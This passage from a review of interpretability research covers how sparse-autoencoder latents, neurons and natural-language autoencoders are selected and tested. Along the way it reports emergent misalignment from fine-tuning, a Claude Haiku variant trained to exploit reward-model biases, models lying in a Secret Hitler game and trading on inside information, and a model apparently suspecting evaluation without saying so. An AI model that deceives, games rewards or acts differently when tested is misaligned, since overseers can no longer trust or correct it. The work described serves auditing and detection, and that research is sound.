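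The attribution and activation lists differ in their data as well as their ranking method. The attribution list uses graded completions from one model, while the activation list uses two models and no grades. Some of the attribution list's advantage may therefore come from the grades. Ranking latents by how much their activations differ between the malicious and harmless completions would help separate the effect of the grades from that of the ranking method.

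Attribution also requires labels, because a person or a model must sort the completions into good and bad. Random grading errors shrink attribution differences just as they shrink differences in mean activation. If the grader mistakes rudeness for malice, latents for rudeness rank higher.

With so few pairs, an unrelated latent can also have a large average attribution difference by chance. If two million unrelated latents had independent, normally distributed attribution differences, the highest average would typically be about five standard errors above zero. With 35 pairs, that is about 0.85 times the standard deviation of a single pair's difference, and with 148 it is 0.41 times. This is a good reason to follow attribution with a steering test on new completions.

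### Where the approximation fails

Attribution assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average one. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and one latent raises x from 0 to 6. Without the latent, the probability of the first answer would fall from 99.8% to 50% and the loss would rise by 0.69. But the loss curve is nearly flat at x = 6 because the probability is already close to 100%, so attribution estimates a rise of only 0.015 and makes a decisive latent look unimportant. Methods that need more computation can reduce this error, for example by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations.

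The approximation is excellent for small changes, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. Guo and colleagues tested it on 380 combinations of a latent and a task, chosen by a coefficient based on activations, by steering a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. Attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases, and the median ratio of measured to estimated effect was between 1.000 and 1.001. The activation-based coefficients overestimated the effect by a factor of about a hundred. When they steered by ten standard deviations, attribution still had the right sign in 379 of the 380 cases, and in 712 of 756 cases selected by another rule, though a correct sign doesn't mean that the estimated size is correct.

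The formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder. It measures how far the activation vector extends along a latent's direction, which can be far even when the latent is inactive, because directions overlap. Attribution estimates what contributed to the completions a model produced. A latent that stayed at its average level scores zero, even if using it to steer the model would have a strong effect. For this reason, Dupré la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions sampled from the model itself.

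### Filtering candidates by cause and repair

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept the ranking by activation but added stricter causal tests. Their aim was to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice to get a misaligned version, then selected latents from an SAE with about 131,000:

1. Rank latents by the change in their average activation on Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts. Keep the 250 that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
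2. Steer the original model with each latent in the direction of its change, and the misaligned model in the opposite direction. Score each latent by the rise in misalignment in the first model plus the fall in the second, and shortlist the top 40 from each group.
3. Steer with each shortlisted latent at a range of strengths, find the strongest that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 latents that do best.

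With one answer per prompt, the second step takes 44,000 answers, while testing every latent would take about 11.5 million. From the final candidates, the main experiments kept those that could cause misalignment in the original model, then ranked them by how much they repaired the misaligned model. Ranking by both effects together worked about as well.

It is useful to test both adding and subtracting a feature, because the results can differ. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains one dictionary on two models and looks for latents whose decoder vectors differ in size between them. It found two such latents in models with emergent misalignment. Adding the main one to the original model strongly induced misalignment, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect in reducing misalignment. The fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce the behaviour.

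Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again, penalizing the squared distance each selected latent moved from its value in that model, but only for movement in the direction associated with misalignment. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of 29 prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a much stronger one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. They also used the latents found with financial advice when training in six fields. One setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers, while the model still learned to give the bad advice in the training data.

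To check whether the causal tests mattered, they penalised two other sets of 20 latents. Penalising a random set did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 latents with the largest activation changes reduced it somewhat, but much less than penalising the 20 that had passed the tests. So a large activation change was some evidence of a causal role, but choosing among the same candidates with steering tests worked better.

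When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty, including when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment. Repeating the selection then found new latents in the same layer that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The first 20 latents therefore had a causal role, but the model could learn to produce the behaviour without them.

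### Bringing back an erased cat

Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it stops drawing something, which gives a different kind of model pair. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding directions from the original model could bring the concept back. In one experiment, they erased cats from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared five rules for choosing latents.

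Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in the animal, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. For each latent, they calculated the mean difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt in the original model. They then calculated A, which is the size of this mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the difference across pairs. They also calculated R, the share of the mean difference that remains in the edited model. If a latent's mean difference falls from 2.0 to 0.2, R is 0.1.

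Each of the five rules selected ten latents at each of three places in the network. The strength of the intervention, its overall size and the method for setting the latents' relative weights were the same for all five. The table shows how many of 48 new images an automatic detector counted as containing a cat.

| Rule for choosing latents | Cats detected |
|---|---|
| Absolute mean difference | 2 of 48 |
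| Standardised difference, A | 1 of 48 |
| A × R, for differences that survived the edit | 0 of 48 |
| A × (1 − R), for differences that the edit weakened | 8 of 48 |
| Score from SAeUron, an earlier erasure method | 21 of 48 |

Matched random latents produced no cats. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the labels were certain. Standardising the mean difference didn't help. Choosing latents whose difference had weakened may have helped, but the gap between 2 and 8 could be due to chance, especially as the images cover only six kinds of scene. The gap between 2 and 21 is too large to be due to chance.

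The comparison shows that two activation-based rules can select latents with very different effects, and that the size of the mean difference doesn't predict which will work. It doesn't test selection by activation against selection by causal effect, because the SAeUron score is also based on activations. The result covers one concept and one erasure method, at a strength chosen for the A × (1 − R) rule. The detector can also respond to cat fur when no cat is present.

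Latents with large mean differences did better in a wider comparison across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. They restored the concept in 22% of images on average, compared with 40% for the A × (1 − R) rule and 2% for random latents. Shi and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they had looked at some of the test images while developing the method.

### The same quirk, trained in different ways

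Before a researcher can test a latent's causal role, the latent has to stand out from the other changes. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how training affects whether it does in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 small language models with harmless hidden quirks, such as recommending Italian dishes whenever food comes up or mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

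For 12 of these models, all based on Gemma-3-1B, the researchers ranked SAE latents by how much more they activated than in the original model and kept up to 150. A language model then judged how many latents had descriptions related to the quirk. Some descriptions will seem related by chance, so the researchers also had each quirk's judge assess models with the other quirk. They fitted a distribution to these control scores and used its 95th percentile as a noise floor.

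On 50 prompts unrelated to either quirk, only one of the 12 models scored above its noise floor. In that model, a submarine model trained on example conversations mixed with unrelated ones, 6.2% of latents were related to the quirk, against a floor of 5.7%. If none of the models had a real signal and their scores were independent, at least one would still exceed its floor 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The floors are also imprecise, because each rests on only seven control scores.

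The result changed when the prompts were about food or military subjects. All five submarine models then scored above the noise floor, but only one of the seven Italian-food models did, and only when the researchers weighted latents by how much their activation had increased. That model had learned its preference from synthetic documents with no unrelated text mixed in. An auditor would have to suspect the right subject to choose these prompts. Wang and colleagues likewise used prompts that brought out the behaviour or came from the training data.

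The SAE results are too noisy to rank the training methods, but the results of another technique in the study differed widely between two of them. Szablewski and colleagues gave the activation differences to a language model trained to describe activations in words, then used a second model to identify the quirk. It was right 41.1% of the time on average for directly trained models and 16.3% for models trained to imitate another model's answers, although both groups showed the quirk about equally often.

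The SAE test relied on descriptions of the latents and didn't include steering, so it would have missed a latent like the "provocative" one. That latent's description as political argument gives little hint of how it affects a model's answers.

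## How unsupervised methods find features, and how far those can be trusted

A comparison of labelled groups can select only from the available features, which in most of the studies above were SAE latents. Training an SAE requires no labels but relies on assumptions, and a concept that doesn't fit them may have no latent to select.

### What replaces the labels

Activations alone don't determine a set of features, because many different sets of directions can sum to the same vectors. An unsupervised method has to add an assumption about structure. SAEs assume sparsity, meaning that a few latents are enough to rebuild each activation vector. The researcher also supplies the text that the activations come from.

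Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that sparsity can be enough to single out one set of directions. Suppose a model builds every activation vector from M directions, using at most K at once. Suppose also that its inputs cover all combinations of K, and that different sparse combinations never give nearly the same vector. Then any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K directions at once. They compare this to a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree on its own, this person would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

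The argument fails if trees never appear without sidewalks in the corpus. The sparsest solution then uses one latent for both, and more text of the same kind won't split it. Comparing labelled groups also can't separate two properties that coincide on every example.

Rare concepts are hard to find because the loss is an average over the corpus. Suppose a concept occurs once in a million tokens, and a latent for it would reduce the squared error by 1 each time. That lowers the average error by 0.000001. A latent that reduces the error by only 0.01 on one token in a thousand lowers the average ten times as much, so an SAE with room for only one of them will tend to learn the second.

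Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found such a gap when studying a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. The model had learned about the biases from synthetic documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents auditing the model with an SAE trained on generic text found latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

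Sparsity also works poorly for any quantity that is present to some degree in every token, because a latent for it would always be active. The preference for few active latents causes absorption.

### From latents to descriptions

A latent's description can be tested. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o-mini write each description from up to 15 passages. They then gave a second copy of the model the description, 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, and asked it to sort the passages into those two groups. The description's score is the share of correct answers.

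Researchers use their judgement well before anyone reads the result, when they choose the corpus, the number of latents, how many latents can be active at once and which passages to show. They use it again at the end, when they read "deception and betrayal" and decide that this is the concept of interest.

This scoring method can also give high scores to descriptions that are far too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to budget speeches but is described as "political text". All 50 activating passages are political, and perhaps two of the 50 random ones are too. The second model then gets 98 out of 100 right. Political passages that don't activate the latent would expose the mistake, but random sampling supplies very few of them.

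Such a description also covers only a feature's inputs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a neuron that adds "John" to the output, but as Shone and Dunlap point out, the neuron's automated description doesn't mention John.

### Different seeds, different latents

The latents an SAE learns depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights, as well as on sparsity and the corpus. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the seed. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. Latents also differed between seeds across several layers, three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' values were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only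 the K largest values, even at the same level of sparsity.

A post by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reports an overlap of about 53% between two TopK SAEs in one setting, and less overlap between larger SAEs. Many of the latents without a counterpart were still interpretable, so they are not simply noise, but an interpretable latent may not turn up in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

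Labelled selection may rank first a latent that has no equivalent in another SAE. If 30% of latents had a counterpart regardless of rank, about two or three in a list of eight would have one. The overlap may be higher near the top of a ranking. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 conference paper, estimates how likely each latent is to have a similar one in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. A latent for a rare concept could still be unstable, because it contributes little to either task on average.

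Peng and colleagues respond to the instability findings by arguing that an SAE too small to hold every direction learns the most common ones. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,000-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different corpora shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

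They also looked at hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Some general features disappeared as the SAE grew, as one would expect from feature splitting, but returned at a still larger size. At every level, recovery was best with 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

Both sets of results can be true, because a stable core of common features can exist while most of a large dictionary changes from one run to the next. Seventy percent of 4,000 latents is 2,800, which is about 2% of an SAE with 131,000. According to the theory, a larger SAE can help a researcher find a latent for something uncommon, but the evidence for stability is strongest for common features.

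### Dictionaries with random parts

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives.

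Korznikov and colleagues built such alternatives for SAEs. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, keeping part of each one random:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

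The table shows the headline comparison.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with selected latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure tests whether replacing a city's latent values with another city's changes the country the model names without changing, say, the language.

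The soft-frozen decoder, which explains 0.79 of the variance, can still learn a lot, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, but a latent that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can turn enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on two of the measures. They explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, and with one SAE design they scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE.

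On the test that uses labelled selection, though, even the frozen versions did almost as well as the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent whose mean activation differed most between the labelled groups and trained a probe on it. At one level of sparsity, the probe's accuracy was 0.70 for both the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder, and 0.65 for the one with a frozen encoder. Finding a latent that separates labelled groups is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, even if their directions are random.

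The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each data point from about 20 of them, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

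When the directions differed widely in frequency, as concepts in text do, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity in this set-up, so an SAE can explain much of the variance with those alone.

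These results limit what follows from the theorem of Peng and colleagues. Their guarantee for smaller dictionaries covers those whose loss is close to the lowest possible, and ordinary training may not get that close. The results also complicate the case against TopK, which depends most on the seed in real models but recovered the most true directions here. However, the synthetic directions occur independently, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current tests rather than a judgment on SAEs, and suggest that a new design should have to beat the random baselines by a wide margin.

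### Latents described as deception

A researcher can avoid labelled examples by searching feature descriptions for a concept. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues tried this for deception in *The Secret Agenda* (2025). They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. A prepared transcript puts the model in the sixth round as the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth and may win if it lies. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

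The Gemma Scope SAE latents described as "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one relevant latent, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents whose descriptions concerned deception. In one variant the factions were snails and slugs, and the model led the slugs. It kept claiming to be a snail whether they turned the latents fully up or fully down. Turning down a latent for bananas with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning them.

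The most likely explanation is that the descriptions correctly identify latents that respond to text about deception, but these latents may play no part when the model itself lies. The descriptions are based on passages that activate a latent strongly, and a corpus contains many passages about deception, such as accounts of betrayals, but few in which a model is lying. The game also allows bluffing, so the lies may be role-play.

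DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast this failure with a test on insider trading. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't execute it, or refused. They then ran the responses through two SAEs. One was for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and had descriptions of its latents, and the other was for the 70-billion-parameter version and had none. For both SAEs, a plot that places similar activation patterns close together showed the trades and the refusals in separate clusters.

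This result depended on labels, so it was not a success for label-free discovery. The researchers needed the sorted responses to see that the clusters matched anything, and they chose the most discriminating latents by the absolute mean difference between trades and refusals, which is the simplest form of labelled selection. This selection has the usual weakness that the groups differ in something other than deception. Four of the top latents in the smaller model have descriptions about quantity fields in data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, and a response that makes a trade would activate such latents whether or not it was deceptive. The main text also describes no test on held-out responses.

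The two experiments use different models and tasks, so they can't show that ignoring descriptions works better than reading them. The Secret Agenda result is still a clear reason for caution when searching by description, because a wrong description misdirects the search just as wrong labels misdirect a ranking.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latents with text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, train two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation vector h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and outputs a vector R(z). Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

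L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

This method assumes that language can express what an activation contains. The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the original passages. At that point the pair explains 30–40% of the variance, and further training raises this to 60–80%. The verbaliser still writes in the style of the summaries afterwards, with short paragraphs under topic headings.

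The explanations contain many false statements about the model's input text, and the rate of false statements stays about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a well-known chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations get broad themes right more often than details, and that a claim is more reliable when it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect is too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

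We can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about what the model believes. The researchers faced this problem when explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. For each response, they took the explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the response as aware of testing if an automatic grader found a reference to testing in any of them. They then changed the conditions in three ways that should affect the model's suspicion.

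First they compared test transcripts with real use. Their measure flagged awareness of testing in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. The share of transcripts flagged exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model's output never expressed suspicion. Next they steered the model with the difference in activations between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt without the announcement. Steering towards awareness raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in each, though some of the falls could have been due to chance.

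The grader had agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. If it wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations, independently of each other, about 78% of responses would have at least one false flag among their 50 explanations. The low rate in coding sessions shows that such errors are much rarer there. But the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the method found awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it, because the 50 tokens usually didn't include any from the relevant sentence.

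All of this validation depends on labelled groups: tests versus real use, announced versus unannounced tests, and original versus realistic prompts. These labels are easy to get right because they describe the prompt, not the model's beliefs. The explanations themselves did not need labels. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found the cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their responses had not. It would have been hard to think of the right labels for this problem in advance.

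Explanations also helped AI agents audit the Haiku model. Agents that could read them identified the reward-model biases as the root cause even without access to the model's training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the audited model and already contains that model's knowledge of the invented study. The layer also mattered, as explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them.

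Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further towards uses of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on problems such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

### Separating a judgement from its expression

Another approach uses pairs of activations from the same input. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether an answer was correct and varied how the models had to reply. A linear probe fitted when "Yes" means correct can mix the judgement that the answer is correct with the preparation to say "Yes", because the two largely coincide in the training data.

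Their correction has three steps:

1. Fit a direction w as the difference of means between activations for correct and incorrect answers, using labels.
2. Run the same inputs under different instructions, such as replying with "Yes" or "No" or with "A" or "B", and subtract the activations in pairs. Find the few directions that recur in these differences (typically eight) and store them as perpendicular columns of unit length in a matrix E. This step uses no labels.
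3. Remove the part of w that lies along those directions, which leaves w − EEᵀw.

For example, suppose the first of two activations is 1 if the model classifies an answer as correct and −1 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if it is about to output "No". If the question is "Is the answer correct?", the two activations always match, and a probe fitted to the labels has weights w = (1, 1). If the question becomes "Is the answer incorrect?", a correct answer has activations (1, −1) and an incorrect one has (−1, 1). The probe gives both a score of zero, so it can't separate them. Setting the second weight to zero gives w = (1, 0), which separates them again.

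The table shows AUROC when the question is negated. The last column is for a probe fitted with labels under the negated question.

| Judgement | Original probe | After removal | Fitted to the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Statement follows from another | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Response is safe | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Removing random directions, or the directions in which activations vary most, did not help. The directions for each task were found without using that task's negated question, though negated questions from other tasks were used.

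The method is "label-free" only in how it finds the directions it removes; the probe still comes from labelled groups. A baseline that used labels under both "A or B" and "B or A" replies did about as well, so the benefit is that nobody has to label examples for a second way of replying. The method would also remove any direction that carries both the judgement and its expression, so it assumes that changing the instruction leaves the judgement unchanged. Jang and colleagues checked part of this assumption by using only pairs in which the model expressed the same judgement both times, and found the same pattern.

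### Reading neurons directly

Studying a model's neurons directly requires no second network, so the results don't depend on that network's random seed. This approach looked hopeless in 2023. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in one small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, besides the 90% of cases with one main function, Cammarata now estimates that about 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained.

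Much of the difference depends on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these inputs were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. Counting the neurons' functions therefore took a good deal of judgement, even though finding the neurons required no labels.

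Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support the hypothesis with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the same lenient comparison as before. They also used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

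inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of these has a clear description, nobody can read that many for one token. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer, and Arora and colleagues use gradients to find them. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested the claim about 90% and is planning a labelling study to do so.

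The corpus matters for neurons too, because their descriptions are based on the passages that someone has examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters responds to both Goodfire papers by recalling that the field began as an effort to explain and anticipate behaviour in unforeseen situations. A neuron with one function on ordinary text may have another on text outside the sample.

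Shone and Dunlap reduce this dependence by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They report that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. In their second article, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. The chosen neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

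## Labelled selection and unsupervised discovery compared and combined

Comparing labelled groups can find only features related to the label. If a latent has the same distribution in both groups, its mean difference is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its mutual information with the label is 0, however strongly the model represents the concept. Suppose an auditor sorts a model's replies by whether they conceal something and ranks latents by mean difference. One latent has the value 40 in half the replies of each group and 0 in the rest, so it averages 20 in both groups and its mean difference is 0. Another averages 0.5 in the concealing replies and 0.3 in the others, so its mean difference is 0.2 and it ranks higher. The first latent may track something the auditor would want to know about, but collecting more data won't raise its rank.

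Careful experimental design makes the limit stricter. When paired inputs differ in only one attribute, everything else cancels, so the comparison isolates that attribute but can't reveal anything else. Comparing honest and deceptive replies would not have uncovered the training-data mistake that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, unless such cases happened to be more common in one group.

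### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weak tools for acting on known concepts but strong ones for discovering unknown concepts. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept, for example by asking what makes people click on a news headline. "Unknown" means only that the researcher can't name the answer in advance. A researcher may be familiar with surprise, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

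They argue that SAEs do worse on known concepts because the alternatives are strong. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the originals has an advantage. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt works well because developers have trained models to follow instructions. But an SAE produces a long list of fairly precise concepts that a researcher can filter by any criterion, which neither a probe nor a prompt does.

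Unreliable latents also do less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a researcher has used a latent to find a concept, they can label texts for that concept directly, without the latent. If a latent for protests misses some headlines about protests, the researcher can still include those headlines in the later test. In detection, the same misses are errors in the final result.

In an example with no outcome to predict, Lindsey and others (2025) studied how a language model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, they found that features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active as soon as the first line ended. The model had apparently chosen its rhyme before writing the second line, and experiments that changed those features confirmed this. To find this with labelled groups, they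 would first have had to suspect that the model plans ahead.

However, checking hypotheses afterwards can expose a latent that suggests something false, but it cannot reveal a concept that the SAE failed to learn, because nobody thinks of testing it. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results on known concepts to information lost in reconstruction, and that information is also unavailable for discovery.

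### Why SAEs did badly in AxBench

The main negative results concern known concepts, as the argument requires, but they have several causes. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. For each concept, they tested the latent with that description, the latent that best separated the labelled training texts, and several methods that don't need an SAE.

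| Method | Detection (mean AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent selected with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Selecting the latent with labels closes 90% of the detection gap between the described latent and the difference of means (0.222 of 0.247). Most of the SAE's poor result therefore comes from descriptions that fit their latents badly, as Wu and colleagues partly suspect. The concept was known in every row, so whether it was known can't explain the difference. Counting words works about as well as the best latent, which suggests these concepts were easy to detect.

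Selecting a latent with labels did not improve steering. Prompting scored more than five times as high as either latent, which fits Peng and colleagues' explanation.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting prompts with harmful intent, a task where they had expected SAEs to do well. Some prompts used a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training) to disguise the intent, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example in a request to count its words. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They reasoned that a probe on a few meaningful latents would work better on new prompts because it would be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training prompts.

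Instead, an ordinary probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B generalised better, and was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Choosing the latents by mean difference rather than penalised regression barely changed the results. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

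A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which is direct evidence that the SAE had discarded relevant information. After these and other results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

The researchers did find latents useful for spotting accidental differences between their datasets, such as prompts that ended in a bracket. They removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe. Finding such differences is a form of discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues achieved similar results with simple methods without SAEs, so SAEs don't have a clear advantage even at this task.

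In a comment on the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even if the decomposition were perfect, a probe limited to a few latents might work no better on new prompts than an ordinary probe. Marks would prefer a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use. Marks and others had done this to remove gender from a classifier that predicts occupations from short biographies.

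That case falls between "known" and "unknown" because the researcher knows that gender is the problem but has no labelled data that isolate it. If gender and occupation coincide on every example, no contrast score can separate the two, but reading the latents' descriptions might. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from such cases, and perhaps only 35% from finding problems that nobody anticipated.

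One reason for doubt is that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, as Marks acknowledges. Someone replying to Marks raised another, questioning whether the data will often be missing, since researchers could put the same effort into creating it.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* returns to the steering test in *AxBench* and blames the poor result partly on how Wu and colleagues selected latents. Its output score works as follows:

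1. Project the latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with and without a large increase in the latent.
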